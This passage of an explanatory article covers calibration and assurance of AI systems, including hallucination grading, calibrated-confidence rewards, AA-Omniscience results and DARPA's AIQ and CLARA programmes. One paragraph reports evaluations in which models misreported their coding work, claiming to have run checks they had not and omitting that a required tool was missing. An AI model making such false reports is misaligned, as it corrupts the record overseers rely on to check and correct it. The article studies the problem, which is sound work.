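A penalty rewards abstention only if the model can identify answers that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right half the time. Under the 75% rule, it still answers and loses an average of one point per question. The new grading would reveal this overconfidence without correcting it.

Kalai and colleagues also report no experiment in which changed grading led developers to build models that make fewer false statements. A test score affects a model only if developers train the model to improve it or use it to choose between versions. Developers plausibly do this for famous tests, but that is an argument about incentives, and the size of the effect is unknown.

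They argue that separate tests for hallucination (plausible false statements) cannot outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. Events since then count somewhat against this. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) put the model's top score on such a test in its headline, so a company can now gain publicity from at least one of these tests.

The three categories are also crude. A wrong middle initial and an invented court case each count as one error, and a long biography with a single false date counts as a failure. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that "sometime in autumn" may be a better reply than either a guessed date or "I don't know".

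*Innovation* (2026) raises a problem with the earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala, from which the birthday result comes. That theory counts any statement that could appear in the source of the training documents as a fact, so a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it produced a true sentence that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training data contain no errors. Neither point affects the calculations about guessing.

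### Rewarding calibrated confidence in training

Reinforcement learning often uses the same right-or-wrong score as the tests. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose training language models to reason about their uncertainty as well. The Brier score shows how a reward can do this. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

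reward = c − (q − c)²

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states a confidence of 0.6, its average reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. If it states 1, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20, and if it states 0.3, the average is 0.27. Stating the true probability, p, gives the highest average reward, which is p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

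Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Squaring the difference between q and c also matters. If the penalty were the plain distance between them, claiming certainty in the example would give a reward of 0.20, while stating the honest 0.6 would give only 0.12. Like the Brier score, the reward also favours a model that can separate its good answers from its bad ones.

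The mathematics guarantees that honest confidence has the highest expected reward on the training questions, but not that training will find that solution or that the confidence will stay accurate on other kinds of question. Someone must also be able to check the answers, which is easier in arithmetic than in intelligence analysis.

### Accuracy and calibration in 2026

Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration nearly always improved with model size. However, across the tasks in one large collection, they found no noticeable correlation between a model's accuracy and its calibration.

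A falling calibration error can also be misleading. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, models state their confidence in each answer. A model that always states 100% has a calibration error equal to its error rate, which is 0.90 at 10% accuracy. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives Anthropic's own figure of 74.2% accuracy for Claude Fable 5.2 with access to tools. At that accuracy, a model that always stated 100% would have a calibration error of 0.258, more than two-thirds lower, even if it were no better at recognizing its own mistakes. The accuracy figure alone doesn't show Fable 5.2's actual calibration error, or whether it is overconfident or underconfident.

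Developers publish far more about accuracy than about calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported ones. Neither measure accounts for the model's confidence, and calibration is not among the seven safety points that OpenAI lists as most important for the launch. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) criticizes developers more broadly for rarely reporting results on tests of responsible AI.

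The best current evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced it, also attributes unreliable answers to accuracy-based testing. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. When the test appeared, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By August 2026, the best score Artificial Analysis reported was 43, for Claude Fable 5.

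In October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Gemini 4 Carbon then scored 54 on the harder version. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right. The other figures in the table are calculated from the published ones, ignoring partly right answers. The last column applies the penalty of 3 that Kalai's rule sets for a 75% threshold.

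| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Net score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 | −1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Original | 61% | 24% | 15% | 37 | −11 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Harder | about 56% | about 2% | about 42% | 54 | about 50 |

If the figures for Gemini 4 Carbon are right, about 97% of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 75% for Fable 5. Voss's article is a secondary report, so the split is less certain than the net score. The versions also differ, so the Claude and Gemini rows aren't directly comparable. Still, the models differed far more in how often they abstained than in how much they got right.

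Fable 5's wrong answers do not prove that it is badly calibrated. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. A perfectly calibrated model that followed this rule could easily be right on only 75% of the questions it answered. The net score combines knowledge with willingness to abstain. A user who needs 90% reliability would want to see the results at that threshold.

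A low hallucination rate can be almost meaningless on its own, because a model can reach one by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few. In August, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. In April, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%.

Newer versions of a model are not always better at judging when to abstain. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error, whereas an ordinary accuracy test would have shown an improvement.

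### Confidence in a long task

An agent that works for hours has to be right about a whole plan, not just one answer. Its confidence should reflect whether the plan can work, whether the agent will carry out each step correctly, and whether the computer or the world will behave as expected. The agent should also update its confidence as it works. A confidence of 0.6 at the start might reasonably rise to 0.9 once the hardest step has succeeded.

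The methods for short answers do not transfer easily to long tasks. P(True) gained less from extra samples on code than on trivia. Semantic entropy treats different meanings as a sign of doubt, but two plans can differ at every step and both succeed. Checking calibration is also slow. A tester needs around 100 tasks given 80% confidence to measure their success rate to within about eight percentage points. If each task takes eight hours, that is 800 hours of work for a single confidence level.

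Published evidence is thin and mostly concerns what agents report when they have finished. OpenAI tested how often its models misrepresented their work in coding tasks, for example by claiming to have run a check they had not run. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the task required a search tool that was unavailable, and Sol omitted that fact from its report ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke such behaviour, so the ratios are weak evidence about ordinary use. A false report of success is worse than a badly calibrated forecast because it also corrupts the record needed to check forecasts.

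Anthropic had teams of experts use Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems for up to 16 hours. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's conclusion that the model was very capable at reviewing literature and analysing data but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". It tended to treat small variations on existing work as more original than they were. Expert graders reached this judgement without comparing stated probabilities with outcomes. Most participants nevertheless said they could not have finished the task in the time without the model, and people who depend on it that much have little time to check which of its ideas are new.

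## AI Quantified and CLARA: guarantees before deployment

A commander deciding whether to deploy a language model needs to know beforehand which kinds of question it will get right, but the model can attach a confidence to an answer only after someone has asked the question. DARPA's competency programme had robots estimate in advance how well they would perform, using simulations and past experience. Two newer programmes aim for mathematical guarantees. Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) looks for theory that predicts when a generative model will have a capability. Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) joins learned systems to logical reasoning, so that a computer can check each conclusion by proof.

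### What AI Quantified is meant to predict

DARPA announced AIQ in May 2024 under Patrick Shafto, a mathematician from Rutgers University. DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) compares current evaluations to quizzes written for people. A person who can answer a question can usually still answer it after a slight rewording, but a language model may give a completely different reply. A model's quiz score therefore doesn't establish how it would do on reworded questions, let alone in real use.

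The programme's hypothesis, in DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), is that mathematics combined with better measurement and modelling can guarantee what a system will be able to do. DARPA divided the problem into three levels:

| Level | What the theory should predict |
|---|---|
| Specific problems | How a model will do on problems close to those it has been tested on |
| Classes of problems | How it will do across a whole ability, such as logical reasoning, and when a task combines several abilities |
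| Natural classes | Which model or design will do best on a given class, ideally before anyone trains it |

DARPA's solicitation cites an example of what theory might explain. Some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew, but Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the way answers were scored caused many of these jumps. If a ten-token answer counts as right only when every token is right, raising a model's accuracy per token from 80% to 95% raises the share of right answers from 11% to 60%. Someone who tracked accuracy per token would have seen steady improvement and could have predicted the jump.

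Theory teams derive the results, and separate evaluation teams test them on full-scale models. No organisation can work on both, so none tests its own predictions. DARPA planned two 18-month phases, the first covering specific problems and classes, and the second covering combinations of classes and model designs.

For specific problems, predictions should fall within 5% of the test value. If a model scores 80% and the 5% is relative, the prediction must be within four percentage points. On a test of 200 questions, even a theory that predicted the model's true accuracy exactly would miss that target by chance about one time in six. With 2,000 questions, it would almost never miss.

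### The evaluation toolkit and the published results

Kitware, a software company, leads test and evaluation under a $3.7 million contract, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). It is building MAGNET, a toolkit in which an "evaluation card" records a theoretical claim and its assumptions. The software then runs experiments that could disprove the claim. A card might claim, for example, that rewording arithmetic questions changes a model's accuracy by no more than two points.

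A correctly proved theorem holds whenever its assumptions do, so a failed experiment means that the real model violated an assumption, unless the cause was chance or a software fault. MAGNET is therefore useful mainly for testing assumptions, which a proof does not check. The abstract of *MAGNET*, a workshop paper from late 2025, still described the toolkit as a prototype.

In July 2026, Shafto reviewed the programme's first year at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. In the abstract of his talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, he wrote that there is "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment", but that he would highlight promising approaches. According to Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026), he covered MAGNET and recent work using AI to translate theories into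 Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean can confirm that a guarantee follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to find out whether a particular model satisfies them.

No programme-wide results appear to be public, so it is unclear how often the theory teams' predictions have come within 5%.

### What testing alone can guarantee

DARPA itself helped to establish the kind of testing that AIQ is meant to improve on. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces it to the late 1980s, when the agency began judging programs on data their developers had not seen. Such tests can support a real guarantee. If a system fails with probability p, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is

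(1 − p)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of passing 300 tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A system that passes all 300 therefore has a failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For n tests with no failures, this limit is roughly 3 ÷ n. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

This calculation needs no theory of how the system works, but it applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose 30 of the 300 test images showed snow. For a unit that fights only in snow, only those 30 passes are relevant, and they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. If none of the images showed snow, the tests would put no limit on the failure rate in snow. The number of independent tests can also be smaller than it looks. If the 300 tests were 30 questions worded ten ways each, and the model always got all ten wordings of a question right or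 all ten wrong, the limit would again be 9.5%.

The guarantee can extend to a known shift in the mix of cases. If no kind of case is more than five times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most five times the rate in testing, so a limit of 1% becomes 5%. This covers a place where half the images show snow, compared with a tenth in testing, provided that the snow there looks like the snow in the tests. It doesn't cover a new kind of camouflage that was absent from the tests, because there is no finite limit on how many times more common it is in use.

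### Reaching cases that nobody tested

A guarantee for untested cases needs some link between those cases and the tested ones. One candidate in DARPA's solicitation is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a function can change. Suppose a network estimates distance, and its error can change by at most 2 km for each unit of difference between images. If its error on one tested image is 0.1 km, its error on every untested image within 0.2 units of it is at most 0.5 km.

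This helps only if the limit on the network's rate of change is small. For the network that mistook the altered panda for a gibbon, that limit would have to be so high that each test would cover almost nothing beyond the image tested.

DARPA credited the idea to Carey Priebe, a statistician at Johns Hopkins University. Browder, Duh, Priebe and colleagues (2026) tested a similar assumption on a program that translates English into Zulu, in *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models*. They placed sentences on a two-dimensional map according to a numerical summary of their meaning. They then chose four training sentences at random, took the ten new sentences closest to the middle of the area between them, and checked whether the machine translations of those ten fell between the human translations of the original four. Over 500 repetitions,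 an average of 5.5 out of ten did, so similar inputs led to similar outputs only some of the time.

Generalisation bounds take another route. They limit how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. A simple version, for errors between 0 and 1, is

true error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) ÷ (2n))

N is the number of models that training could have produced, n is the number of independent training examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings. With a billion training documents, the square root is about 6.2, which is useless as a bound because an error rate cannot exceed 1. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) likewise attributes the failure of such bounds on language models to the number of parameters.

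Compressing the model makes N smaller. If the same model fitted into 100 million bits, the square root would be about 0.19. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Lotfi and colleagues used extreme compression in 2024 to get the first informative bounds for large language models. But even a tight bound covers only new documents from the same source as the training data, the same restriction that applied to the 300 tests.

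### A theorem about predicting test scores

Priebe also worked on a theorem about AIQ's central task, predicting how a model will do on questions it has not answered. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's score on a test from the scores of models that give similar answers. It is unclear whether AIQ paid for the work, and no theorem that clearly came from the programme appears to be public.

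Their method begins with a table of similarities between models. To fill in the entry for two models, the software compares every answer from one with every answer from the other, and gives more weight to pairs of answers to similar questions. The models never have to answer the same question. The squared distance between models A and B is then

similarity of A to itself + similarity of B to itself − 2 × similarity of A to B

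If two models each have a similarity of 0.9 to themselves and 0.8 to each other, the squared distance between them is 0.2. If their similarity to each other were 0.5, the squared distance would be 0.8. The software uses these distances to make a map with a point for each model, and predicts a new model's score from the scores of its neighbours. If the nearest two scored 72% and 76%, the prediction might be 74%.

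Because each model has answered only some of the possible questions, its place on the map is an estimate. Helm and colleagues proved that, once the estimated map is lined up with the true one, every model's error in position is at most

C × (1 + β) ÷ (κ² × √λ) × n × √(ln(4n²/δ) ÷ (2m))

Here n is the number of models, m is the smallest number of questions any model answered, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. κ measures how similar the questions were across models. C is a constant, and λ and β describe how clearly the map's main directions stand out from the rest.

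The bound shrinks with the square root of m, so halving it takes four times as many questions. It grows quickly when models answer different kinds of question. If κ falls by half, the bound quadruples, and each model has to answer 16 times as many questions to bring it back down.

The bound is too loose to serve as a margin of error. With 93 models, 144 questions each and δ at 5%, the part of the formula that contains n and m is about 20, while no two models can be more than about 1.4 apart if similarities lie between 0 and 1. With every other term set to 1, reducing the bound to 0.1 would take almost 6 million questions per model. The theorem shows that the map eventually becomes accurate and what slows this down, but it does not show that the map is accurate after 144 questions.

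A second theorem shows that, with enough reference models, the average squared error of the method's predictions is very likely to be no higher than that of an older method that compared only answers to identical questions. When the models share no questions, the older method can do no better than predict the average score every time. Suppose scores have a variance of 0.04 (a typical spread of 20 points) and the map accounts for 0.03 of that variance. The new method's average squared error can then approach 0.01 (a typical error of about 10 points).

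The experiments are more informative about accuracy. The table gives the average error, in points out of 100, when a model has answered only one or eight questions from each test.

| Collection of tests | Questions answered | Score on those questions alone | Helm's method | Combined with other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (18 tests, 93 models) | 1 | 29.2 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| HELM | 8 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 7.3 |
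| Every Eval Ever (16 tests, 45 models) | 1 | 22.4 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Every Eval Ever | 8 | 8.1 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Using evidence from other models cut the error by more than half with one question. With eight questions, the method on its own did slightly worse on the first collection than scoring the eight answers. The best result was an average error of 5 points, which would still leave many individual predictions outside DARPA's 5% limit.

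The theorem about predictions assumes that the new model is an independent draw from the same population as the reference models. This is the assumption behind the 300 tests, applied to models instead of cases. A slightly adapted version of a familiar model may nearly meet it, but a new design may not, and a buyer most needs a prediction for a new design. The method predicts a score on a known test, and even an accurate prediction may be a poor guide to performance in the field. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that performance can fall sharply after mild changes to the inputs.

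### CLARA: conclusions with proofs

CLARA is meant to build assurance into a system by having it prove its conclusions. Benjamin Grosof, the programme's manager, presented it to possible contractors in February 2026. In his slides, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026), he rated machine learning as widely applicable but weak on assurance and explanation. He rated automated reasoning, in which a computer applies logical rules to facts, as strong on both but narrow. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* reports that DARPA believes the need for assurance is slowing the military's adoption of AI.

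One of Grosof's examples is a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus. A system might permit a strike only if the object is a launcher and there is no bus within 500 metres. To justify permitting a strike, it would list the rule and the two facts, and a separate program could check that the conclusion follows. If the conclusion was wrong, an engineer could trace the error to a particular line of the justification.

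Such rules have worked well for paperwork. Grosof cites a 2015 pilot he helped build, which checked transactions against a US banking regulation. He estimates that it was about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual process and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms. But a bank already has its transactions on record, whereas a weapon system has to get many of its facts from images.

The programme has two phases, lasting 15 and nine months. In both, systems must be fully verifiable and make no more errors than the best existing ones. The time they take to reach conclusions must not increase drastically as the amount of knowledge grows. Grosof told proposers to assume a start in June 2026, so it is too early to expect results.

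### A valid proof from a wrong fact

If a network mistakes the bus for a lorry, the system can still prove that the strike is permitted, and the proof checker will accept the proof because each step follows from the one before. An out-of-date database can cause the same failure. A rule against striking schools would not have protected the school at Minab, which was still listed as part of a military compound. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) states that the guarantees it proposes hold only relative to a safety specification and a model of the world.

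The reasoning therefore has to account for the learned part's uncertainty. Grosof points to DeepProbLog, a system in which a neural network assigns probabilities to facts and rules compute the probability of the conclusion. Suppose the network gives "launcher" a probability of 0.95 and "no bus nearby" a probability of 0.98. If the network's errors on the two facts are independent, the probability that the strike is permitted is 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93. If the system required a probability of at least 0.99, it would pass the case to a person. A system that rounded both facts up to "true" would have permitted the strike and produced a complete proof that it was allowed.

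This protects people on the bus only if the probabilities are accurate. If the network wrongly gave each fact a probability of 0.999, the conclusion's would be 0.998 and it would pass the threshold.

The independence assumption can be just as dangerous. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss a bus 10% of the time, and the system concludes there is no bus if neither detects one. If their errors are independent, both miss it 1% of the time, but this rises to 10% if the same obstruction causes all the misses.

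Grosof calculates that, without assuming independence, describing every possible relationship among 600 true-or-false statements takes 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the universe. Splitting the statements into 60 independent groups of ten reduces this to about 61,000. That makes the reasoning practical, but the probabilities would be wrong if fog affected several groups at once. Grosof also lists another structure of the same size, and CLARA's researchers may find others that allow for shared causes.

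None of the metrics in Grosof's slides measures calibration. He proposes to measure reliability by the area under the ROC curve or something similar, but that area depends only on how the system ranks cases. A system that gave a probability of 0.99 to every strike it should permit and 0.98 to every strike it should forbid would get a perfect score, even though it would permit every strike if the threshold were 0.95.

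DARPA addressed this gap more directly in the AI Forge report of June 2026, where one research challenge calls for models with an "internal, reliable awareness of their own uncertainty". Such models would recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask a person for guidance when the stakes were high. Researchers must supply tests that give evidence of this behaviour, though the challenge sets no numerical target. A model that always asked for help would meet part of the description, so a useful test would also have to count unnecessary requests.

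### Has the third wave arrived?

Large neural networks trained on data can now do much of the reasoning, explanation and adaptation that Launchbury expected to require explanatory models of the world. A current language model can point to a cat's ears and paws, as he wanted, and GPT-5.5 solved about three-quarters of Singh's altered computer tasks.

The strongest evidence of reasoning comes from mathematics. *Ripple* (2026) describes about 768,000 lines of Lean on computing with chemical reactions. AI agents using publicly available models from Anthropic and OpenAI wrote almost all of it and found gaps in the mathematics. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a lecture, reports second-hand that Claude finished the project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Both examples show how far statistical learning has come since Launchbury's talk. Grosof's slides cite two 2025 papers that question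 whether language models really reason, but work like *Ripple* has weakened that objection.

DARPA's recent programmes are based on the view that AI systems still lack assurance. The agency has a reason to stress this gap, since it is seeking proposals to fill it, but researchers elsewhere agree. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems will behave. A model's written explanation doesn't provide that assurance either, because it can be convincing and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

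The mathematical successes fit both views. The models found the proofs, but people can rely on the results because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. Lean's checker consists of hand-written logical rules, which DARPA would put in the first wave. Combining such a checker with a learned system is close to what CLARA is trying to build. So far the combination works best where a computer can check the whole answer, whereas an analyst studying a picture of a building has no equivalent program to confirm that it isn't a school.

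If the third wave is defined as a set of abilities, most of them have arrived, though not in the way Launchbury expected. Learned systems are still "individually unreliable," as he complained, because nobody can yet establish in advance which of their answers will be wrong.
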